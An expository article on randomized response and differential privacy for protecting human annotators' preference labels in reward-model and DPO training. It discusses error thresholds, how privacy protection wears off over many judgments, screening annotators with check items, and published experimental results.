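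Hiring more people does not weaken anyone's protection, because ε depends only on the design, as Karmakar and Ghosh (2025) point out in *Optimal Differentially Private Randomized Response Designs to Collect Sensitive Binary Data*. They recommend setting a limit on ε first and then working out how many people the study needs, because researchers who plan only for precision can end up with weak protection. Their example is the forced-response question about tax returns, with an ε of 2.30, in Höglinger and Jann's Mechanical Turk survey.

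Some designs seem to offer the same protection with fewer people. Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and van der Heijden (2005), in *How to Improve the Efficiency of Randomised Response Designs*, compared six designs and found forced response among the most efficient. If 20% of people have the sensitive trait and 75% of answers are honest, they calculate that a well-tuned forced response design needs 1.9 times as many people as a direct question. By the formula above, Warner's design with p = 0.75 needs 5.7 times as many as a direct question.

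Most of that saving comes from weaker protection. The efficient version forces a "yes" on only 5% of people, so a "yes" is 16 times as likely from someone with the trait as from someone without it, compared with 3 times in Warner's design. To lower the ratio to 3 for both answers, forced response would have to let only half of people answer honestly, force a "yes" on a quarter, and force a "no" on a quarter. It would then produce the same data as Warner's design, with the same precision.

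Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues also suggest exploiting people's poor intuitions about chance. In the version with two dice, respondents answer honestly on six of the eleven possible totals and give a preset answer on the rest. They may therefore think a preset answer is almost as likely as an honest one, although the real chance is 25%. This might work in a short survey, but annotators who roll the dice hundreds of times would probably notice the difference, and then have reason to doubt the requester's other assurances.

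### When more honesty makes up for the noise

Direct questions give a precise estimate of the wrong number if annotators hide their preferences. Statisticians combine the two kinds of error by adding the squared bias to the variance, which gives the mean squared error. Suppose direct questioning has a bias of b and randomization leaves a bias of r. Ignoring a small change in sampling variance when people lie, randomization reduces the total error only if:

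b² − r² > p(1 − p)/(n(2p − 1)²)

With 1,000 annotators and p = 0.75, the right-hand side is 0.00075. If randomization makes everyone honest, r is zero, and b must exceed the square root of 0.00075, or about 2.7 percentage points.

This differs from the usual trade-off between privacy and accuracy. Abowd and Schmutte (2018), in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, ask how much accuracy a national statistics office should give up to protect people's data. They measure error against the figure the office would have published without protection, so in their model noise can only reduce accuracy. If frightened annotators give false answers to direct questions, the unprotected figure is wrong too, and noise that makes them more honest can remove more error than it adds.

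Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) calculated similar thresholds in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* for the item count technique, in which people report only how many statements on a list apply to them. They estimate that its results are about 14 times as variable as those of a direct question. According to a correction, *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, sensitivity bias must exceed 5.6 points with 1,000 people, or 3.9 points with 2,000, before the technique is worth using. The thresholds for Warner's design at p = 0.75 are about half as large, at 2.7 and 1.9 points.

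Biases of that size are common but not universal. Blair and colleagues compared 30 years of item counts with direct questions and found gaps that were typically under 10 points. People overstated their support for authoritarian governments by about 14 points and understated vote buying by about 8, but showed almost no bias in reporting racial and religious prejudice. No one has measured the equivalent gap for preference judgments, so a requester can't assume that it exceeds 2.7 points.

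Suppose 30% of annotators prefer the frank reply but only 20% admit it when asked directly, a gap of 10 points. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points at p = 0.75.

| Judgments | Direct questioning | Randomized, everyone honest | Randomized, half of those hiding become honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 44 | 44 |
| 100 | 10.8 | 9.8 | 10.9 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
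| 10,000 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 5.1 |

More judgments hardly improve the direct estimate. They greatly improve the randomized one, but only down to whatever bias remains.

The threshold is therefore higher if only some annotators become honest. With 1,000 annotators, the direct bias must exceed 3.2 points instead of 2.7 if half of those who would have hidden their preference become honest, and 6.3 points if only a tenth do. These figures assume that software flips the answers, so it randomizes false answers in the same way as true ones.

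At p = 0.75, even annotators who prefer the approved reply should record "frank" a quarter of the time, and the correction allows for this. An annotator who prefers the frank reply but ignores her spinner and always records "approved" therefore lowers the estimate 1.5 times as much as she would by lying in answer to a direct question. When everyone who still hides a preference does this, randomization reduces the bias only if more than a third of those who would lie under direct questioning follow their spinners instead.

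### Five annotators, or two hundred pairs

With only five annotators on a pair, the threshold rises to about 39 points. In this example, the bias from direct questioning could not exceed 30 points, even if every annotator who preferred the frank reply lied. The correction can also give impossible results in such small groups. It estimates the true share at −50%, −10%, 30%, 70%, 110% or 150%, depending on how many of the five recorded answers are "frank". Even if all five annotators prefer the frank reply, there is about a 10% chance that most of the recorded answers will favour the other one.

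But a reward model doesn't need a good estimate for every pair, since it learns patterns that many pairs share. If five annotators judge each of 200 pairs in which one reply is franker than the other, the requester has 1,000 judgments about frankness. The flips are independent, so they tend to cancel out, but a shared reluctance to choose the franker reply does not, because it shifts the results for every pair in the same direction. For the average preference across those pairs, the threshold is again about 2.7 points.

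Pooling helps less with rare features. If only three pairs include a certain kind of joke, pooling their 15 judgments still leaves a threshold of 22 points. Pooling can also hide differences between contexts, since frankness might be welcome in feedback on a business plan but unwelcome in a message to a grieving friend.

The same limits apply to an experiment that compares direct with randomized answers. Suppose it tests a single pair of replies with 1,000 annotators in each group, and about 20% choose the frank reply when asked directly. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if randomization raised that share by about 9 points or more. Researchers would need many sensitive pairs to detect a smaller effect at a reasonable cost.

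Pooling also means the noise adds relatively little error when each person judges many pairs. Suppose 50 annotators judge 20 pairs each, and each annotator always prefers either the frank reply or the approved one. If annotators in general split 30–70 between the two, the standard error is 6.5 points for direct questions and 7.0 for randomized ones. The flips add little because most of the uncertainty comes from which 50 people the requester happened to hire. But 20 related answers reveal a lot about the person who gave them.

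### How protection wears off

The values of ε for one person's judgments add up. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) note in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* that this total is the lowest possible if the guarantee must hold without exception. Ten judgments at ln 3 each can therefore multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

That would happen only if all ten recorded answers indicated the same attitude, and typical results are less extreme. If all ten pairs reveal one attitude, such as a liking for frank replies, each "frank" answer triples the odds that the annotator has it, and each "approved" answer divides them by three. Opposite answers cancel, so only the net count matters. An annotator who always prefers the frank reply will average 7.5 "frank" answers and 2.5 "approved" ones, a net count of 5. That net count would move a requester from even odds to 243 to 1 (3⁵ = 243).

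In a record of ten answers, the numbers of "frank" and "approved" answers always differ by an even number. Seven "frank" and three "approved" give odds of 81 to 1, and eight and two give 729 to 1. The record has about a 2% chance of pointing to the wrong attitude and a 6% chance of being evenly split.

Kairouz and colleagues also calculated how much smaller the limit becomes if the guarantee is allowed to fail occasionally. For these ten judgments, their formula lowers it from 59,049 to 6,561 if the guarantee may fail with a probability of about 5%, which would not reassure many annotators. *Heavy Hitters and the Structure of Local Privacy* (2017) shows, more hopefully, that the loss over k randomized answers grows roughly with the square root of k, again apart from a small failure probability.

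That slower growth helps when each answer reveals very little. At ε = 0.1 (p of about 0.525), 100 related answers would give an average net count of 5 and multiply the odds by only about 1.6. But for a 30–70 split, the requester would need more than 400 times as many annotators as with honest direct answers. At p = 0.75, the average net count after 100 answers is 50, which leaves hardly any doubt.

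Gadotti, Annamalai and colleagues (2023), in *Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy*, tested this kind of inference on Apple's system for learning which emojis people choose. Each phone sends at most one emoji a day, after randomizing it with ε = 4. Researchers usually recommend keeping ε at or below ln 3 (about 1.1). The team simulated 150,000 users and tried to work out which of six skin tones each one used most, so a random guess would be right 17% of the time.

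An attacker who knew how popular each emoji was in general guessed correctly for 29% of users after a week of reports and 64% after six months. With 90 reports, an attacker who guessed only for the 5% of users they were most confident about made no mistakes. People who often used emojis with a skin tone and usually chose the same tone were much easier to identify than others. An annotator with strong, consistent opinions would be similarly exposed, although she may have the most reason to want protection.

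Apple says it removes identifiers once the reports arrive, which would prevent anyone from combining a user's reports. As Gadotti and colleagues point out, users have to trust Apple to do this, although local randomization is supposed to make trust unnecessary. If users could be sure Apple did it, they would hardly need the randomization. The same problem applies to annotators whose requester promises to unlink their judgments.

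The requester could instead limit how many related pairs each person judges. At two pairs each, a set of 1,000 judgments on frankness would need 500 annotators instead of 50, and the requester would have to pay to train and screen all of them. The wider range of opinions would also make the estimate more precise. But the requester would need to know which pairs reveal the same attitude, and this is not always obvious. Someone's choices about business plans, school essays and medical advice might all show the same liking for bluntness.

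### Finding careless annotators through the noise

Flipping the answers hides mistakes as well as opinions, so it weakens check items, the test tasks with known answers that requesters use to screen annotators. Suppose one annotator gets 90% of check items right and another gets 60%. At p = 0.75, their recorded scores average 70% and 55%, because flipping makes some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 15, and the scores also vary more by chance.

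Each annotator would have to answer about 15 check items under direct questioning, or 81 under randomization (about 5.5 times as many), for the gap to be twice its standard error. Without the extra items, the requester will make more mistakes about whom to keep. The table assumes 20 check items per person and a pass mark about halfway between the two expected scores.

| | Pass mark | Chance of rejecting the 90%-accurate annotator | Chance of keeping the 60%-accurate annotator |
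|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 15 of 20 | 1% | 13% |
| Randomized answers, p = 0.75 | 13 of 20 | 23% | 25% |

Rejecting nearly a quarter of careful annotators would be unfair, since they could fail just because the software flipped too many of their answers. It would also undermine the promise that people won't lose work because of what the record shows.

The requester can still measure the accuracy of the whole group. With 1,000 randomized answers to check items from annotators who are 90% accurate, the accuracy estimate, corrected for the randomization, has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. That would be enough to detect that many annotators are careless, but not to identify which ones.

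A simple solution is to record answers to all factual questions exactly as people give them, and hide the check items among those questions. Few annotators need deniability about whether a reply contains an arithmetic mistake. If only the check items went unrandomized, annotators who know which judgments are protected would also know which tasks are tests, and could save their effort for those. With all factual questions unrandomized, annotators would know that the software flips only answers to questions of taste or opinion, but not which factual questions count towards their score. The scores would show who is careful with facts, though some of those people might still rush through the protected pairs.

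Randomizing only the contested pairs also saves money. If annotators split evenly and p = 0.75, a requester who randomizes every pair must buy four times as many judgments for the same precision. If only a tenth of the pairs are contested and the requester buys extra judgments just for those, the total number of judgments rises by 30%. As with anonymous batches, also randomizing some pairs about harmless matters of taste would make it less obvious which pairs the requester considers sensitive.

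### Estimating accuracy without check items

Computer scientists have also tried to estimate accuracy directly from randomized answers. Truth inference, a family of methods for combining answers from many workers, estimates both the right answer to each task and the reliability of each worker. A typical version starts with a simple average of all workers' answers to each task. It then gives more weight to workers whose answers are close to the averages, recalculates the averages, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

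In *Towards Differentially Private Truth Discovery for Crowd Sensing Systems*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2018) add noise to each person's data separately, then weight people by their estimated quality. They report high accuracy on simulated data and real data from people's devices.

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Truth Inference on Sparse Crowdsourcing Data with Local Differential Privacy*, found that simple randomization works poorly when each worker answers only a few tasks. They wanted to hide which tasks a worker had answered as well as the answers, so their version of randomized response sometimes replaced a blank with an invented answer. They calculated that the average error could reach 3.6 points on a scale from 0 to 9 when ε = 1 and workers answered a tenth of the tasks.

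Their alternative uses matrix factorization, which summarizes each worker's answers as a short list of numbers. The requester first sends every worker a randomly generated description of each task. The worker's device adds noise while finding the numbers that best link those descriptions to the worker's answers, then uses these numbers to generate a full set of answers to send back. In a similar example, the average error was at most 1.8 points. The method also beat simple randomization in most tests on two real datasets, including one in which 825 people scored about 11,000 websites for adult content.

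The advantage may be smaller for preference judgments. The requester usually assigns the pairs and already knows who judged which, so the software has no blanks to hide. In both real datasets, the right score was 0 for more than 72% of tasks, which penalized methods that filled blanks with scores from across the scale. The guarantee also covers only one answer at a time, so protection would still weaken for someone who answered many related questions.

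A more basic problem is that truth inference treats disagreement about preferences as error. Suppose 100 annotators judge a series of similar pairs without any randomization, and 30 of them always prefer the frank reply. The first average puts support for the frank reply at 30%. Because the other 70 annotators are closer to that average, the weighting rule that Sun and colleagues use gives each of them more than twice the weight of a dissenter. The estimate falls to 16% in the next round and 7% in the one after, and keeps moving towards zero. An algorithm meant to remove careless answers would thus remove the minority opinion that randomization was supposed to bring out. A requester who wants to weight annotators by quality would be safer using only their scores on unrandomized check items.

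## Training experiments with randomized preference labels

A requester usually wants to train a model on the judgments it buys, not just estimate how many annotators prefer the frank reply. Training can use these judgments, called labels, while keeping each one private. *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues) defines this privacy as a guarantee that changing one label makes no possible trained model more than e^ε times as likely. The guarantee doesn't protect the prompts and replies, which is usually fine for annotation because the requester already has them.

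### Undoing the flips in the reward model

Let s be the probability, under the Bradley–Terry model, that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B. With a keep probability of p, the recorded label favours A with probability:

P(label favours A) = ps + (1 − p)(1 − s)

At p = 0.75, the probability that the recorded label favors A stays between 25% and 75%, however much better A is. A developer who ignores the flips will therefore tend to estimate a score lead of at most ln 3 (about 1.10), even for a reply that everybody prefers.

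The obvious remedy is to use this probability in place of s when fitting the scores. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2024), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, could guarantee the accuracy of that method only when ε was fairly large, meaning that protection was weak. They therefore changed the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Let ℓ(A) = −ln s be the usual penalty for a label favouring A, and ℓ(B) = −ln(1 − s) the penalty for one favouring B. When the recorded label favours A, the corrected loss is:

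pℓ(A) − (1 − p)ℓ(B)

When the label favours B, the two penalties swap places. For an annotator who really prefers A, the average over the random flips is:

p[pℓ(A) − (1 − p)ℓ(B)] + (1 − p)[pℓ(B) − (1 − p)ℓ(A)] = (2p − 1)ℓ(A)

The ℓ(B) terms cancel, leaving the penalty for the real judgment multiplied by a constant. The constant doesn't affect which scores fit best. For example, if the annotator prefers A and the model gives A a 30% chance, the usual penalty is 1.20. At p = 0.75, the corrected loss is 0.81 when the label is kept and −0.03 when it is flipped, so the expected loss is 0.60, half the usual penalty.

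The corrected loss cancels the effect of the random flips only on average. For a single label, it keeps falling as the model becomes more certain that the label is right, so a large neural network could lower it without limit by memorizing individual labels. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this in their analysis by capping the size of the model's parameters.

### How many comparisons the flips use up

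Chowdhury and colleagues studied a reward model that scores each reply as a weighted sum of d features. Training estimates the d weights from n comparisons. They proved that if annotators randomize their labels before anyone else sees them, privacy adds an error of at least the order of:

(1 / (e^ε − 1)) · √(d/n)

The added error doubles when the model has four times as many weights and halves when there are four times as many comparisons. Lowering ε from 1.10 to 0.1 without increasing the added error takes about 360 times as many comparisons. No training method can beat this limit, and the corrected loss comes within a constant factor of it when the features and weights are bounded. The formula leaves out that constant, so a requester can use it to compare settings but not to calculate exactly how many annotators to hire.

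The added error falls faster as comparisons increase if the trainer sees the real judgments and adds noise during training. In that case, collecting ten times as many comparisons divides the error by about 10 instead of 3.2. Chowdhury and colleagues tested their methods only on simulated data.

Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, extended the theory to the chatbot itself. Developers commonly penalize a chatbot for drifting too far from its original version, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With this penalty, they showed that the chatbot's shortfall from the best achievable result is of the order of 1 / ((e^ε − 1)²n) for ε up to 1, leaving out logarithmic factors, and they proved a matching lower bound. Doubling the number of comparisons, n, therefore halves the shortfall. The shortfall shrinks faster than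 the error in the reward weights because, close to the best result, a small error in the rewards lowers the result by only about the square of that error.

In the paper's analysis, n randomized comparisons are worth (2p − 1)²n ordinary ones, or a quarter of n at p = 0.75. The experiments tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, with 38,821 comparisons from a public dataset collected by the AI company Anthropic. The table also gives the equivalent number of ordinary comparisons under this rule.

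| Training | Equivalent ordinary comparisons | Win rate on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 53.8% |
| Randomized labels, ε = 0.1 | about 100 | 53.0% |
| Randomized labels, ε = 0.5 | about 2,300 | 55.4% |
| Randomized labels, ε = 2 | about 22,500 | 60.7% |
| Original labels | 38,821 | 70.4% |

At ε = 0.1, the model learned nothing useful. The gap between the last two rows overstates how much privacy worsens the results, because Wu and colleagues trained on the original labels with a different method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. They propose that annotators randomize their own labels, so nobody else has to be trusted with the real ones. In the experiment, though, the researchers flipped labels that Anthropic already had.

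### Corrected and uncorrected labels compared

The clearest test of the correction is in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, August 2026). The paper compares ordinary DPO on flipped labels with a new method, PrivDPO, which randomly changes the size and direction of each training step. These steps are algebraically identical to those produced by flipping the label and then using Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected loss, divided by 2p − 1, although the paper presents PrivDPO as an alternative to randomized response. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the correction itself.

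The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which the trained model favoured the same reply as the dataset's label. The models have about 3 billion parameters, and the labels come from Anthropic's dataset of 161,000 comparisons.

| Model | Original labels | ε = 1, uncorrected | ε = 1, corrected | ε = 0.5, uncorrected | ε = 0.5, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 62.5 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 54.6 | 56.9 |
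| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.8 | 60.3 | 63.6 | 58.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 66.2 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 59.0 | 61.1 |

The correction helped every time, though the smallest gains were no larger than the roughly 1-point variation Jiang and colleagues saw between repeated runs. It helped larger models more. At ε = 0.5, it raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 55.5% to 65.2%. When GPT-4.1 compared replies from the 3-billion-parameter models at that setting, it chose the corrected model over the uncorrected one 58% to 70% of the time. It chose the corrected model over one trained on the original labels 40% to 49% of the time, a fairly small loss given a keep probability of only 0.62.

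Jiang and colleagues assume that the trainer holds the real judgments and that the threat comes from outsiders who study the finished model. This threat is real, since after ordinary DPO a simple attack improved guesses about training labels by 7 to 10 percentage points more than guesses about labels not used in training. With PrivDPO, the difference was below 1 point. Because PrivDPO is equivalent to flipping labels, annotators could also flip the labels themselves, and the requester would not need to see their real judgments. The developer could then reuse the flipped labels without further loss of privacy, whereas PrivDPO loses more privacy with each pass through the data.

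Randomly flipping labels doesn't hide annotators' choices if the requester uses the real labels elsewhere. Developers often first train a chatbot to imitate the preferred replies, and this can reveal which reply the annotator chose. Jiang and colleagues avoided this by training on both replies equally.

### Using a partly trained model to improve the labels

Ghazi and colleagues had already suggested training in stages, with a model from one stage helping to randomize labels for the next. If the model is confident about an answer, their method can rule out unlikely alternatives before adding noise. When there are only two replies, ruling one out leaves only the model's choice. The method therefore records that choice and ignores the annotator's label if the model's confidence exceeds p. Otherwise, it randomizes the annotator's label in the usual way.

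Teku, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *PROPS*, adapted this idea for chatbots. They randomize all the labels by flipping some at random, train a model on half of them, and use it to predict the labels in the other half. They estimate the model's error rate by counting how often its predictions disagree with the randomized labels and removing the expected effect of the flips, using the same algebra as Warner's estimator. If the predictions and labels disagree on 40% of pairs at p = 0.75, the model's estimated error rate is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.50 = 30%. They then combine the predictions with the randomized labels and continue training. Since PROPS needs only randomized labels, annotators don't have to trust anyone with their real judgments.

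Teku and colleagues show that the combination always follows whichever is more accurate, the model's prediction or the randomized label. In their published error rates for ε = 0.1, the model was wrong about 41% of the time, while flips made 47.5% of the labels wrong. PROPS would therefore replace every label in the other half with the model's prediction. That may reduce the noise, but it also overrides annotators whose opinions the model doesn't predict, including people with minority views.

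PROPS reportedly achieved up to 2.5 times the win rate of ordinary training on randomized labels at the same ε. GPT-4 judged the replies to about 100 test prompts. The table shows the win-tie rate for PROPS, in percent, on two datasets.

| ε | AlpacaEval: Pythia-1B | AlpacaEval: GPT2-Large | AlpacaEval: GPT2-Medium | Truthy-DPO: Pythia-1B | Truthy-DPO: GPT2-Large | Truthy-DPO: GPT2-Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
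| 0.1 | 52.2 | 46.8 | 55.4 | 66.4 | 61.6 | 72.2 |
| 0.5 | 64.8 | 75.6 | 86.2 | 56.0 | 71.2 | 60.8 |
| 1 | 59.4 | 70.8 | 84.4 | 63.4 | 52.4 | 46.4 |
| 2 | 51.0 | 37.6 | 75.4 | 62.2 | 58.0 | 54.8 |

PROPS usually did better, but not always, and the headline figure is one of its best results at ε = 0.1. The large gains at ε = 0.5 and ε = 1 are puzzling. According to the published error rates, the flipped labels were more accurate than the model at those settings, so PROPS would have used the same labels as ordinary training. If those rates are typical, those gains must come from something else, such as training in two rounds. All three models are small by current standards, with a billion parameters or fewer.

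### Protecting everything one person says

These methods all protect one label at a time, but privacy losses add up when an annotator judges many related pairs. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, aimed to protect all of a person's labels together. With randomized response, someone who gives m labels under a total limit of ε has only ε/m for each. If the total is 3 and the person gives 50 labels, each label is kept with probability 0.515, barely better than a coin toss. By Wu and colleagues' rule, 90,000 such labels from 1,800 people would be worth about 80 labels without randomization.

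Asking each person for more labels makes this worse. Doubling the labels per person doubles the data, but each label then carries only about a quarter as much information, so the total information falls by about half.

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, AUP-RLHF, does not flip the labels. For each person, it calculates the average change that their labels would make to the reward model. It then removes people whose changes are far from most others', averages the rest and adds noise to the result. The noise can be smaller because no single person has much influence on the average. But annotators must trust the trainer with all their real judgments. Removing outliers could also exclude the annotators who most often disagree with the majority.

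Zhang and colleagues tested the method with Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-2-7B on film reviews and on summaries of Reddit posts. It beat the other methods that protected all of a person's labels. But at ε = 3, the trained models' summaries won less than half of their comparisons with summaries from the same models before preference training. At ε = 8, Gemma's win rate rose from 39% to 63%. That setting allows the odds to change by a factor of almost 3,000, so it gives very little guaranteed protection to an annotator worried about a determined requester.

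### Synthetic comparisons and private reward models

Another approach replaces the real comparisons with artificial ones. In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, Gao and Yang (2026) group private comparisons that seem to reflect similar tastes and train a small reward model on each group, adding noise at each step. A language model then writes several replies to public prompts, and the reward models choose the best and worst reply to each. Developers can train as many chatbots as they like on the resulting pairs without further loss of privacy. The method protects the prompts and replies as well as the judgments, but whoever creates the artificial data must hold the real data.

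With Anthropic's dataset and ε = 2, Pythia-2.8B reached a win rate of 56.5% after training on artificial comparisons, 37.0% after private training on the real data, and only 38.7% after training on the real data without privacy. The artificial data therefore had an advantage that privacy cannot explain, and much of it came from the replies, which a stronger model had written. Pythia reached 55.2% just by imitating the preferred replies, before any training on comparisons. Gao and Yang report that their method still did better when the methods being compared used the same prompts or the same reply-writing model. But its success depended on which model wrote the replies. When they trained Llama-3-8B at ε = 4, the win rate was 60% with artificial data from one reply-writing model and 42% with data from another, compared with 46% for private training on real data.

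Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, also protect whole records, because users' prompts may mention things like an illness. They add noise only while training the reward model, then use that model to rank replies from an unchanged chatbot. On Anthropic's data, this worked better than earlier methods with the same privacy guarantee. Here too, the trainer sees every real judgment.

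### Why these experiments cannot show a gain in honesty

In every experiment with real annotators' labels, people answered direct questions, and the researchers added noise afterward, when it could no longer affect the answers. An annotator who had hidden a preference for the frank reply was still recorded as preferring the approved one. The results therefore measure how much privacy protection harms a model's performance, but not any benefit from greater honesty. Some datasets contain no human judgments that could have been dishonest. For example, UltraFeedback, which Jiang and colleagues also used, contains feedback from an AI system.

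The tests would also penalize a model for learning honest preferences. Suppose 60% of annotators really prefer the frank replies, but a third of them hide it, so only 40% of test labels favour those replies. A model trained on honest judgments would choose the frank replies and agree with 40% of the test labels, while a model trained on the dishonest ones would choose the approved replies, agree with 60%, and appear better. Using GPT-4 as a judge avoids the biased labels, but GPT-4's choices may not match what annotators privately prefer.

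To detect a gain in honesty, researchers would have to randomly assign annotators to direct or randomized questions, train a reward model on each group's answers, and test both models against preferences collected through something like an anonymous ballot.

### Why correcting for the flips does not correct the bias

The corrected loss works because the developer knows exactly how often the labels flip, and the flips are equally likely in both directions. People who hide their preferences do so at an unknown rate, usually in one direction, and more on some pairs than on others. The correction can therefore recover what annotators clicked before the random flips, but it can't correct for preferences they hid when clicking.

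The table shows three groups of annotators who would produce the same labels at p = 0.75 if software flipped their clicks.

| Share who prefer the frank reply | Share of them who hide it | Share who click "frank" | Share recorded as "frank" | True lead of the approved reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 20% | 35% | 1.39 |
| 30% | One third | 20% | 35% | 0.85 |
| 40% | Half | 20% | 35% | 0.41 |

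In all three cases, the corrected reward model would learn a lead of 1.39. Collecting a million more labels would make the 35% figure more precise but wouldn't show which row was true. If the same reluctance affected every pair with a frank reply, the model would carry the error over to new prompts. Randomization can prevent this only if it changes what annotators click.
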